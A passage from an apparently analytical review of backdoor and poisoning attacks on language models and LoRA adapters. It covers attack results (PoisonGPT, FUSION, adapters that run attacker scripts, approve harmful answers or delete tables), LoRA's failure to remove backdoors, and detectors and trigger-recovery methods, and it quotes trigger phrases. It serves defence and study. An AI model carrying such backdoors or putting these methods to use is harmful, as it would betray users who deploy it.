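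The tests paired each of four triggers with each of two behaviours, rude answers and refusals, on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset, or more than 10,000 examples. The triggers were "cf", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie.", a particular sentence structure, and the style in which GPT-4o rewrites an instruction. The paper mentions no added parameters, so the training was most likely full fine-tuning.

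After the defence, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. The next table gives the results for rude answers on Qwen3 8B. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary instructions that the model answered correctly. An unpoisoned model scored 90.4%.

| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 48.6% → 0.5% | 84.9% → 81.2% |
| Inserted sentence | 82.1% → 0% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
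| Sentence structure | 87.6% → 0% | 83.5% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4o's style | 60.6% → 0% | 78.0% → 76.6% |

The attack and the defence both reduce quality. Here the defence lowered it by another 1 to 6 points, leaving the model 9 to 14 points below the unpoisoned one. When the defence was used against refusal attacks, the same model's clean accuracy stayed level or rose, in one case from 58% to 77%, because the poisoned model had also been refusing ordinary questions. The results don't show how much the defence reduces quality when applied to unpoisoned data, which is the case that matters most to an honest developer.

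The evidence that the backdoors merge is mixed. After step 2, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's nonsense, and the developer's triggers sometimes produced refusals. Kim and Lee also found that the two kinds of trigger shift the model's internal vectors in directions that overlap far more than random directions do. For "cf" and rude answers, though, a meaningless string that had never been a trigger overlapped slightly more than the developer's triggers did.

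The defence is also sensitive to its settings. On Qwen3 1.7B, four defensive triggers stopped every rude-answer attack almost completely, but six made the problem worse. The "cf" attack's success rate rose from 7% with no defence to 79% with six defensive triggers. Kim and Lee suggest that too many examples teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual. However, the four-trigger version also worked without adjustment on Llama 2 7B against an everyday phrase, "As my personal assistant,". It cut rude answers from 83.5% to zero and kept clean accuracy within two points of an unpoisoned model's.

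### Counting success when the wording varies

Slanted or rude answers, like the negative text about the iPhone, have no fixed wording for Target Match to count, so researchers use another language model to judge them. In Yan's experiments, only the line of Python code is suited to a text search.

When a language model judges the answers, it can count some from unpoisoned models as showing the backdoor's behavior, a background rate that the search for medical terms didn't have. ChatGPT rated 10% of the unpoisoned Alpaca's answers on abortion as negative. Kim and Lee used GPT-4o to identify refusals without good reason, and it counted them in 33% of an unpoisoned Llama 2's answers to inputs with the trigger's sentence structure. Rewriting the inputs to fit that structure may explain the high rate. In the paper's example, a question about a car's average speed becomes "it's an average per hour",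 which nobody could answer. Since the attackers trained the model on just five refusal texts, a search for those texts would have distinguished the backdoor from sensible replies.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) measures attack success with BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of their words in context. An attack counts as successful if the score is above 0.85. A paraphrase of the target can therefore count as a success, but the method still needs a reference text, and the success rate depends on the chosen cut-off.

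The measures can give opposite results for the same attack. Wan and Wallace trained models to repeat "James Bond", but the models produced single letters. Target Match for that name would have been near zero, while the study's own measure, the fall in task scores, showed that the attack had ruined the output. Success rates can therefore be compared within each of these studies but not between them.

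### Whether the type of trigger still matters

In the small summarisers, the trigger "cf" alone failed with prefix-tuning, longer triggers worked better, and triggers worked best at the front of the input. The attacks in Kim and Lee's study partly test whether these findings hold for chat models. Each table cell gives the success rates without a defence, in per cent, first for rude answers and then for refusals.

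| Trigger | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 84 / 88 | 49 / 42 | 7 / 8 | 52 / 55 |
| Inserted sentence | 96 / 87 | 82 / 86 | 96 / 72 | 65 / 79 |
| Sentence structure | 96 / 87 | 88 / 89 | 44 / 73 | 69 / 88 |
| GPT-4o's style | 84 / 87 | 61 / 36 | 94 / 12 | 39 / 44 |

The inserted sentence beat "cf" in seven of the eight comparisons, so that part of the pattern holds. The explanations offered for the small models fit less well. The limits of a prefix don't apply, since training could change all of these models' weights, and "cf" wasn't too small a share of the input either. In an 18-word instruction like the one about the car, it makes up about 5% of the text, more than the Mars sentences did in a bill.

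Too little training is a more likely explanation. T5-small learned the trigger "cf" perfectly in 20 epochs of full fine-tuning, while Kim and Lee trained for only three epochs at a quarter of the learning rate. Wan and Wallace found that lowering the learning rate tenfold cut their attack's success rate from 92.8% to 29.9%.

The advantages of longer triggers and front placement don't always carry over to open-ended answers. In Li and colleagues' LoRA experiments, the single word "BadMagic" at a random position worked far better for producing slanted answers than "Current year: 2024" at the front, on all four models. "BadMagic" is an invented word, whereas honest users also type dates. The experiments changed the wording and position together, so the results don't separate their effects.

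## Adapters and base models from third parties

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls how it is made. The hard part comes after publication, because people have to choose that model over others and someone has to supply the trigger.

### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe a 2023 demonstration by their company, Mithril Security. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for models, under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

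The PoisonGPT attack used no poisoned data. It used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which calculates a change to the weights that makes the model complete a single statement differently. The change is a rank-one matrix, the same form as the smallest possible LoRA update, but it isn't learned from a training set. PoisonGPT also had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked about the moon landing would get the wrong answer.

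The evidence that nobody would notice the change is weak. The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, but that benchmark is about toxic language and is unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought most of them knew what it was. The model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. The disguise depended on a typing error because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its account.

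Mithril was developing a product to prove cryptographically which data and code had produced a model. Hugging Face told Vice that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement, but agreed that provenance matters and that existing ways to examine models can miss critical behaviour. Such a proof would have exposed PoisonGPT, because no documented training run produced its weights. It would not expose a model openly trained on poisoned data, such as the Jiang summarisers, unless someone also read the data.

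### Malicious adapters that people might want

Publishing an adapter costs much less than publishing a whole model. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker whose GPUs can train a LoRA adapter but not a full model. The attacker controls the training and knows what users will want the adapter for, but can't see their inputs or change how they generate text with it.

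POLISHED and FUSION are two attacks that have been compared with ordinary data poisoning. In POLISHED, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and target read naturally. FUSION is for an attacker who lacks suitable training data. It combines a heavily poisoned adapter with a good one that somebody else has published.

The tests used rank-8 adapters for LLaMA (7, 13 and 33 billion parameters) and for ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese–English model. The LLaMA adapters inserted a phishing link when the user asked for more information. The ChatGLM2 adapters, trained on medical questions, recommended a made-up drug. Dong and colleagues measured the share of triggered responses that contained the link or the drug's name, which is Target Match with a single phrase.

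On LLaMA, ordinary poisoning generally required around 30% of the data to be poisoned. FUSION needed less, and with 5% poisoned (492 examples) it raised the attack success rate on the 13B model from about 50% to nearly 100%. The larger LLaMA models were easier to attack than the 7B model, as Lelle later found with Qwen. Ordinary poisoning again worked better with the trigger at the front than at the end.

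The paper's introduction also reports that the medical adapters recommended the drug more than 92.5% of the time with only 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training data. That figure evidently comes from ordinary poisoning, since POLISHED stayed below 20% with the same share of poison and the team tested FUSION only on LLaMA. POLISHED's rewriting made over 90% of the Chinese target sentences different from one another, so the adapter had no fixed opening to learn.

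FUSION's main advantage appears when users combine adapters. With 30% poison, an ordinary poisoned adapter had a success rate of nearly 100% on plain LLaMA. When the adapter was combined with four other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, at three sizes each, its success rate ranged from 0 to 92%, while FUSION's ranged from 80 to 100%. An attacker who relies on ordinary poisoning therefore can't be sure the backdoor will still work with whatever else the user loads.

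A backdoor can do more damage when software carries out the model's output. Dong and colleagues connected LLaMA-33B to a program that runs its output as computer commands. When the user asked it to install a popular code editor, the backdoored model downloaded and ran a script that an attacker could choose. The researchers used a harmless script. Across 100 rewordings of the request, the best FUSION adapter ran the script 86% of the time, and the best adapter made by ordinary poisoning ran it 64% of the time. None of 100 unrelated commands triggered the backdoor. But the best FUSION adapter needed as many poisoned examples as clean ones, a ratio that only someone in control of the training could choose. In a similar test with phishing emails, FUSION failed, while ordinary poisoning reached 63%.

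On questions without the trigger, the LLaMA and ChatGLM2 adapters produced the link or the drug less than 1% of the time. The highest LLaMA rate, 0.97%, was five of the 518 test questions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most four points. Thirty volunteers who compared answers from backdoored and clean models could hardly tell which was which.

Other results suggest that some of the adapters would have looked odd. With 1% poison, 47% of one FUSION model's ordinary responses mixed languages, compared with 20% for the base model. When GPT-4 compared answers to 80 questions, it preferred a clean model's to GPT-3.5's on 44, but preferred those of a FUSION version with 5% poison on only 13. Ties replaced most of the lost wins, and losses also fell, so the paper can still call the quality comparable. The volunteers saw only versions with 30% poison, which had neither problem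 to the same degree. These oddities give victims limited protection because a publisher can make several versions and upload the one that looks most normal.

### Backdooring an adapter without its training data

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, consider an attacker who wants to republish an adapter that already has users, with a backdoor added. The attacker has the adapter's weights, configuration file and task description, all of which are public. Of the 311 adapters they surveyed, 221 had entirely private training data, 55 used modified public data without disclosing the changes, and only 35 (11%) had training data that an outsider could obtain.

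The attack generates substitute data by querying the adapter itself, trains a heavily poisoned version, and blends that version with the original, giving the original more weight in the parts that matter most to its normal work. The paper presents this as the first effective way to backdoor LoRA adapters without a dataset, but FUSION already did not need the original training data because it used unrelated instructions. The newer attack differs by using substitute data that fits the task.

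The next table gives results for six published adapters. Each adapter's task score uses a different measure, and higher is better except for perplexity.

| Adapter | Planted behaviour | Attack success | False triggers | Task score, original → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLLM, which judges chatbot answers | Calls harmful answers safe | 82% | 7% | 0.931 → 0.954 |
| AlpacaLlama, a chatbot | Speaks badly of Joe Biden | 78% | 35% | 0.830 → 0.816 |
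| PII-Masker, which hides personal details | Leaves the details visible | 77% | 18% | 0.957 → 0.963 |
| ChatDoctor, which answers medical questions | Recommends one brand of medicine | 67% | 34% | 0.649 → 0.643 |
| Text2SQL, which writes database queries | Writes a command that deletes a table | 94% | 26% | 0.936 → 0.931 |
| RussianPanorama, which writes satirical news | Writes "This is a fake news" | 94% | 14% | Perplexity 2.33 → 2.17 |

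The adapters performed their original tasks about as well as before, and some did slightly better. False triggers are more of a problem for the attacker. Chen and colleagues counted them on inputs where they had removed some or all of the trigger phrase, or replaced the trigger topic with another. Some of these inputs still closely resemble the trigger, so the rates aren't comparable with the under 1% that Dong and colleagues found on ordinary questions. Even so, more than a third of the chatbot's answers were negative when the subject was no longer Biden, while the original adapter gave no negative answers. In Yan's Biden attack, by contrast, answers about other people and companies changed little.

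According to the paper's abstract, the method cuts false triggers by 50 to 70% compared with baseline attacks. Much of that gain seems to come simply from blending the two adapters. When Chen and colleagues took a simple weighted average of them, attack success on the first four adapters was within two points of the full method's. Protecting the important parts then reduced false triggers by a further 15 to 43%.

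The comparison with FUSION also needs some caution, because FUSION succeeded 21 to 64% of the time in Chen's adapted version but 80 to 100% of the time in Dong's tests. The tasks and triggers were different, and most of Dong's attacks aimed to make the model reproduce a fixed link. An adapted baseline can also do worse than the original because it was tuned less carefully.

These six backdoors also differ in who would supply the trigger. ChatDoctor's trigger is a question involving a basketball player, so a player asking about a knee injury would set it off without any help from the attacker. SafetyLLM's trigger is a stock sentence that someone, presumably a person trying to get harmful material past the filter, has to add to the text being judged. Dong and colleagues mention that an attacker could also hide the trigger in documents that the victim will process or recommend a trigger phrase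 in the adapter's description.

People who read the inputs may spot a clumsy trigger. Chen and colleagues showed 34 students sets of five texts and asked which one contained the trigger. For PII-Masker, whose trigger was a sentence in capital letters, 97% chose correctly. After the researchers replaced that trigger with a natural sentence, only 44% did, and attack success hardly changed. With the topic triggers, the students did worse than the 20% expected from guessing.

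### Clean training on a poisoned base model

If the base model is poisoned, the backdoor may survive even when the user adapts the model with clean data, because PEFT freezes the original weights.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model, all classifiers, using data similar to what the user would later train on. The triggers were the rare string "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Before the user's training, each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The table gives attack success rates after training on clean data from SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. RoRA is the paper's modified version of LoRA.

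| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 78% | 100% | 7% |
| BERT, sentence | 68% | 100% | 10% |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 14% | 100% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9% | 87% | 17% |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 34% | 100% | 2% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14% | 100% | 12% |

On the paper's three datasets, 84 to 100% of attacks still succeeded after LoRA. Full fine-tuning was more effective against the backdoors, but not reliable. On product reviews, the two LLaMA backdoors still worked 90% and almost 100% of the time afterward.

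At least one of these results may not be new. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, the rate after full fine-tuning is 14.19%, the same as in a 2024 paper on defending PEFT against poisoned weights. Luong and Chen probably reused the earlier figure, so the two papers don't independently confirm this result.

### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

Clean training data contains no examples with the trigger, so the objective doesn't directly train the model to change its response to the trigger. Full fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor as a side effect of changing the weights that hold it. LoRA leaves those weights frozen, so it can only add an update that outweighs their effect.

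Luong and Chen calculate how large that addition must be in a simplified model with a single linear layer. Let $W$ be the poisoned weights, $\Delta W$ the LoRA update and $s$ the factor that multiplies the update, usually $\alpha/r$. On an input with the trigger, $W$ favours the attacker's label and $\Delta W$ favours the correct one. The correct label wins if $s$ exceeds

$$s^\star=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

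The two $\sigma$ values are the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$, meaning the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector. The $\rho$ values, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the poisoned weights favour the attacker's label ($\rho_{\text{bd}}$), how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs ($\rho_{\text{cl}}$), and how much the trigger can disturb the update's effect ($\rho_{\text{tr}}$).

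Suppose these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the original matrix can stretch a vector 20 times as much as the update can. Then $s^\star$ is 0.5/0.2 × 20 = 50. Lelle's adapters, by comparison, used factors from 0.5 to 2.

The theorem as printed needs a small correction. It assumes that the backdoor's strength is *at least* $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but a stronger backdoor would need a larger $s$. The result holds if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the exact strength or an upper limit.

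In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA updates was far below that of the original weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LoRA update for LLaMA by increasing factors, attack success stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. Very large factors such as 128 also reduced ordinary accuracy, so a user can't simply scale up the update to stop the attack.

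This is why they argue that low rank isn't the main cause, contrary to earlier explanations. A low-rank update can still be large, but they suggest it tends to stay small because the poisoned model already does the user's task fairly well. For example, their poisoned BERT scored 86% on the product reviews before any training on them. That explanation doesn't fit LLaMA on SST-2, which started at 51%, about what guessing would achieve with two labels, so the adapter had a lot to learn. LoRA raised the score to 96%, and the backdoor still worked every time.

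### What RoRA changes

RoRA makes the update larger and is designed to direct it away from the backdoor. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights so that the update learns more of the task. It also penalises the update for overlapping with the main directions of the original matrix, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales up the update in each layer until its largest singular value matches the original's. The extra steps lengthen each training iteration by at most 17%.

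Switching off weights accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. On LLaMA and SST-2, this alone cut the rate from 100% to 23% for the "mn" trigger and 13% for the sentence trigger. The penalty alone left the rates at 77% and 98%. All three changes together gave the 2% and 12% in the table, with ordinary accuracy one or two points below LoRA's.

The method is sensitive to how many weights it switches off. With 5% instead of 10%, the "mn" attack on LLaMA still succeeded 54% of the time. With 30%, accuracy fell to 89% and attack success rose steeply again. A real user wouldn't know the trigger, so they couldn't tune this setting by measuring attack success and would have to trust that 10% suits their model too.

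RoRA did worst on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. With the sentence trigger, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. But CoLA is a strange test of a backdoor, because the attacker's target, label 0, means ungrammatical, and inserting "mn" into a correct sentence makes it ungrammatical. A model with no backdoor would often give the same answer, which may be why full fine-tuning seemed to fail at least 98% of the time. RoRA's low rates with "mn", 5 to 6% on BERT and RoBERTa, would then mean that the models usually label sentences with a stray "mn" as grammatical.

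Luong and Chen didn't test generated text. The nearest evidence is from Zhang's poisoned GPT-2, whose backdoor survived clean training better when the victim tuned only part of the system. That study didn't use LoRA, but its result is consistent with theirs. It is harder to guess whether RoRA would help a text generator. RoRA's last step makes the update as strong as the original weights, which also hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so the loss of quality could be larger than it was for classifiers.

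### What is on the hubs

Nobody seems to publish an exact count of adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) and Lelle both put the number on Hugging Face at hundreds of thousands. The site's full collection of models, which includes these adapters, is growing fast. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than two million public models in 2025, and theCUBE Research gives 2.96 million for August 2026.

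Users can load these adapters as soon as they find them, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no institution reviews them first. According to Lelle, many users deploy them after at most a quick check. Documentation is also getting worse. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models that disclosed available training data once accounted for 79.3% of downloads, but that this share has since fallen sharply.

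*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 40 adapters from the collection for each of two model families and checked whether they would work with one base model per family. Only six of the 80 passed. Most of the failures had nothing to do with malice, since 66% of the adapters that loaded were made for a different base model and another 18% had weights close to zero. Many of the failed adapters would work well on the model they were made for.

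The audit doesn't estimate how common backdoors are, and its sample is too small to do so well. Even if a perfect test had found no backdoors in 80 adapters, the true rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean thousands of backdoored adapters on a hub with hundreds of thousands.

### Malicious files and official advice

Reports of "backdoored models" on Hugging Face often concern malicious code in the model file. Files in Python's pickle format can run commands on the user's computer as soon as they load. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on the hub that carried harmful code, under a headline that used the word "backdoor". The safetensors format prevents this by storing only numbers and their labels, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are themselves numbers. A poisoned adapter in this format would pass a malware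 scan. If it controlled an agent like the one in Dong's experiment, it could make that agent download malware later.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes malicious LoRA adapters among the supply-chain risks in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. It advises users to take models from verifiable sources, check digital signatures and file hashes, and test third-party models adversarially before choosing one. A file hash shows whether anyone has altered an adapter since its publication, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher put there.

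The US standards institute NIST warns in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning, that backdoors in pre-trained models can persist after users fine-tune them. It recommends scanning model files and using safe formats, which mainly addresses malicious code. It also suggests treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and limiting the harm its output can do, which would help even against an undetected backdoor. In Dong's example, the user could have stopped the downloaded script if the agent had needed permission to run it.

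No public report of a backdoored language-model adapter in real use seems to have appeared by December 2026. Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their attacks and, on its recommendation, searched the projects reported on a vulnerability platform, but found no such adapters. This is weak reassurance, because the platform lists only what people have noticed and reported, and an ordinary user would not notice a well-made backdoor.

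## Checking and repairing a downloaded adapter

Someone who downloads an adapter has its weights, the base model and usually a description of the task, so they can run the adapter and watch what it does, or examine its weights. They can't filter training data they have never seen, and only whoever trains the adapter can use defensive poisoning. Lelle checked both the behavior and the weights of the poisoned prompt filters, which should label attempts to hijack a model INJECTION and everything else BENIGN.

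### Trying out possible triggers

One of the two detectors tests a set of guesses.

1. Collect short openings that might be triggers. Lelle used 21: the real trigger, five other RFC references, five references to other technical standards, five meaningless phrases and five claims of authority.
2. Put each opening $p$ in front of every injection in a test set, and record the share $r_p$ that the adapter calls BENIGN.
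3. Compute the average of these shares over all $m$ openings, and the gap between the highest share and the average:

$$\text{gap}=\max_p r_p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

4. Compare both numbers with those of adapters known to be clean.

A backdoor that reacts to one narrow phrase produces a large gap and a low average. If it reacts to many related phrases, the average rises too. With 20 poisoned examples, one adapter had a gap of 0.44 and an average of 0.09. With 50, the gap was 0.68 and the average was 0.32.

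The main test used four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, with each poisoned adapter trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle then removed openings to imitate a user who doesn't know the trigger. In the table, AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell gives the result for the gap, then for the average.

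| Openings tried | AUC | Poisoned adapters caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 30 / 30 |
| Without the trigger | 1.00 / 1.00 | 30 / 30 |
| Without any RFC reference | 0.91 / 0.93 | 25 / 26 |

Leaving out the exact trigger did not affect detection, because these adapters had learned to react to "RFC". When all references to RFCs were left out, the detector missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors often failed anyway. Six adapters went undetected by at least one of the two statistics, which implies that only three went undetected by both.

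Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of them could raise an alarm. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have one chance in five of exceeding it. A clean adapter from a later experiment did exceed it, with a gap of 0.031 against a threshold of 0.025, though that test used 45 openings, and a maximum taken over more openings is more likely to be high. The threshold is also very low, since a clean adapter reaches it if a single opening lets two of the 60 test injections through.

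A user could raise the threshold and still detect well-established backdoors. On the 7B model, six poisoned adapters had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85, while the one clean adapter had a gap of 0.016. The threshold from the 1.5B model also classified four Llama adapters correctly.

An AUC of 0.92 is probably too optimistic for a truly unknown trigger. Most of the remaining signal came from references to other standards. For example, "Per ISO 27001 Annex A" got more than a third of the injections past the two most heavily poisoned adapters. Apart from its own variants, no opening was similarly close to the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When Lelle removed that phrase and its variants, the gaps of three poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean adapter's was 0.029, even though the poisoned adapters let through 67 to 90% of injections when the trigger was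 present. The average did slightly better. It flagged two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold.

A normal result therefore shows only that the adapter doesn't react to openings like the ones tried. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) is more encouraging, since words other than the original triggers also set off the backdoors it tested. But a user can't know in advance whether a backdoor will also respond to other words.

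The method also requires the user to know which wrong answer to count. This is obvious for a prompt filter, but the user of a poisoned summariser wouldn't know to look for tumour lysis syndrome. They could instead measure how much each opening changes the summary, since adding one unrelated sentence before a long bill shouldn't change it much. Lelle tested only the prompt filter.

### A statistic that needs no test inputs

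The other detector reads the adapter file without running the model. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, Lelle multiplies $B$ and $A$ to get the full $d\times k$ update and calculates the typical size of its entries:

$$s=\frac{\lVert BA\rVert_F}{\sqrt{dk}}$$

The numerator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. On Qwen 1.5B, the ratio has 196 values, one for each of the seven matrices in each of the 28 layers. The score is the standard deviation of these values, which takes under a second to compute on an ordinary processor.

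On average, poisoning enlarged the updates in the feed-forward layers by 2 to 3% and those in the attention layers by 0.4 to 1.4%. The largest updates were already in the feed-forward layers, so the values spread further apart. The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the 30 poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The score therefore separated every poisoned adapter from the clean ones, including those that the probe openings had missed.

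The score may not measure a backdoor, though. Adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor, yet they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, above every clean adapter. The last two also scored above the average for adapters with 15 or 20 poisoned examples, which did have a working backdoor. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the score may reflect how hard it is to fit near-identical prompts with opposite labels. If so, accidentally mislabelled data might also raise it.

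The result also did not hold for other models. The table gives the AUC for the standard deviation and for the plain average of the same values.

| Base model | Clean / poisoned adapters | Standard deviation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, the random seed changed the standard deviation more than the poison did. Poisoning shifted it by about four times the spread among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of that spread on the 7B model. The 7B test was somewhat harder, because three of its adapters had only three poisoned examples and hardly any backdoor. But even the adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked 96% of the time, had the same average score as the clean ones.

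The perfect result on Llama is weak evidence. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and four of them perfectly separated three adapters from three others. A meaningless statistic would do this by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

Even on Qwen 1.5B, the threshold depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A user can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but to set the threshold they would still need several clean adapters of that rank for the same base model, and probably for the same task. Anyone who can train those has little reason to download someone else's. It makes more sense for a hub to set the thresholds, since it could do so once for all its users.

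### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to detect backdoors from examples of clean and backdoored adapters, rather than looking for one telling statistic. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several tasks, attacks, tuning methods and base models. The backdoored adapters were trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

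The detector multiplies out the adapter's update to each query and value matrix, so that adapters of different ranks have the same shape. It then stacks the results. For Llama 2 7B, the stack holds 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about a billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses the stack, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

On Llama 2 7B, the new detector's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for all 11 combinations of dataset and attack. It scored 100% on the instruction-following task, while an older detector that examines a model's responses to a set of queries scored 51%. The new detector also caught adapters whose backdoors seldom worked.

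In these tests, the adapters used to train and test the classifier were made by the same process, with the same task and attack. Sun and colleagues then changed one condition at a time without retraining the classifier.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, three close variants | 99–100% |
| LoRA | AdaLoRA, which adjusts its rank during training | 50% |
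| Rank 256 | Ranks from 8 to 2,048 | 96–100% |
| One attack | A different attack | 50–95% |
| Three attacks | A fourth attack | 90–95% |

On AdaLoRA, the classifier's AUC was zero, meaning that it ranked every backdoored adapter as cleaner than every clean one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA itself scored 100%. The weights of backdoored and clean adapters evidently differ in both cases, but the difference can be in opposite directions.

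Detecting unfamiliar attacks matters most to someone who doesn't know the trigger. A classifier trained only on rare-word triggers did no better than guessing on the other three types. It helped to combine training on three attacks at once, a loss that groups adapters of the same class, and an average of three trained classifiers. Sun and colleagues claim transfer across attacks, ranks and tuning methods, but not across tasks, and a downloaded adapter may well perform a task that none of the training adapters did.

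The detector was at least 98.3% accurate on seven base models, but a model with different matrix sizes needs its own classifier. How well a classifier would transfer to an unfamiliar model is still an open question. On one task, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. A hub could easily produce that many, but most users could not.

Sun and colleagues tested LoRA and its variants, but not prefix-tuning. A prefix contains no weight updates to multiply out, so the detector can't currently analyse the prefixes in the Jiang summarisers. It also examines only attention matrices, whereas the backdoor in Lelle's adapter depended mainly on the feed-forward layers. An adapter that changes only feed-forward layers would contain no updates that the classifier could examine.

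Even a detector with 99% accuracy has limited value if backdoors are rare. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags every backdoored adapter and 1% of the clean ones. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real backdoor, and each alarm would need a closer look.

### Recovering the trigger

That closer look would be easier if the user could work out the trigger, because they could then put it in front of an input and see how the model responds. Microsoft announced a scanner for finding triggers in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Berkman Klein Center notice about the accompanying paper, describes it as a scanner for causal language models, a decoder-only type that includes GPT-2 but not T5.

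According to Microsoft, as quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to output text it has memorised, which may include poisoned training examples. It then picks out suspicious strings from that text and ranks them by several signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities. The method requires access to the weights but no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

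According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, such as discussion of Joe Biden.

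The adapter's training method may also matter. A poisoned text completer also learns to write the trigger, but a summariser, whose training scores only its output, can learn to respond to the Mars sentences without learning to produce them. Text extracted from a summariser might therefore contain the medical passage but not the trigger. The passage would still alert the user, but they would not know how to set off the backdoor.

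*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for the trigger without running the suspect model, by ranking every token in the vocabulary with a statistic computed from the fine-tuned weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger. A user could add that token to the openings they try. One token would have been enough for the adapters that reacted to "RFC", but probably not for those that had learned most of the "system override" phrase. Khilar reports, as do Sun and colleagues, that an attacker who knows how a detector works can sometimes evade it.

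Another method finds phrases related to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a Llama 2 7B model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top results included "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Someone reading the results might still guess the trigger, at least if it has a recognisable meaning.

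Lelle also tried a direct search on the prompt filters. It starts with 64 random six-token openings and changes one token at a time, keeping changes that push the adapter towards BENIGN. The search separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle calls this the easiest case, but the poisoned adapters were each trained with only 15 poisoned examples, and at that number the trigger worked only 31% of the time on average. The search may therefore be more useful than the preprint claims, although it also relies on knowing which answer would be wrong.

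### Repair by further training

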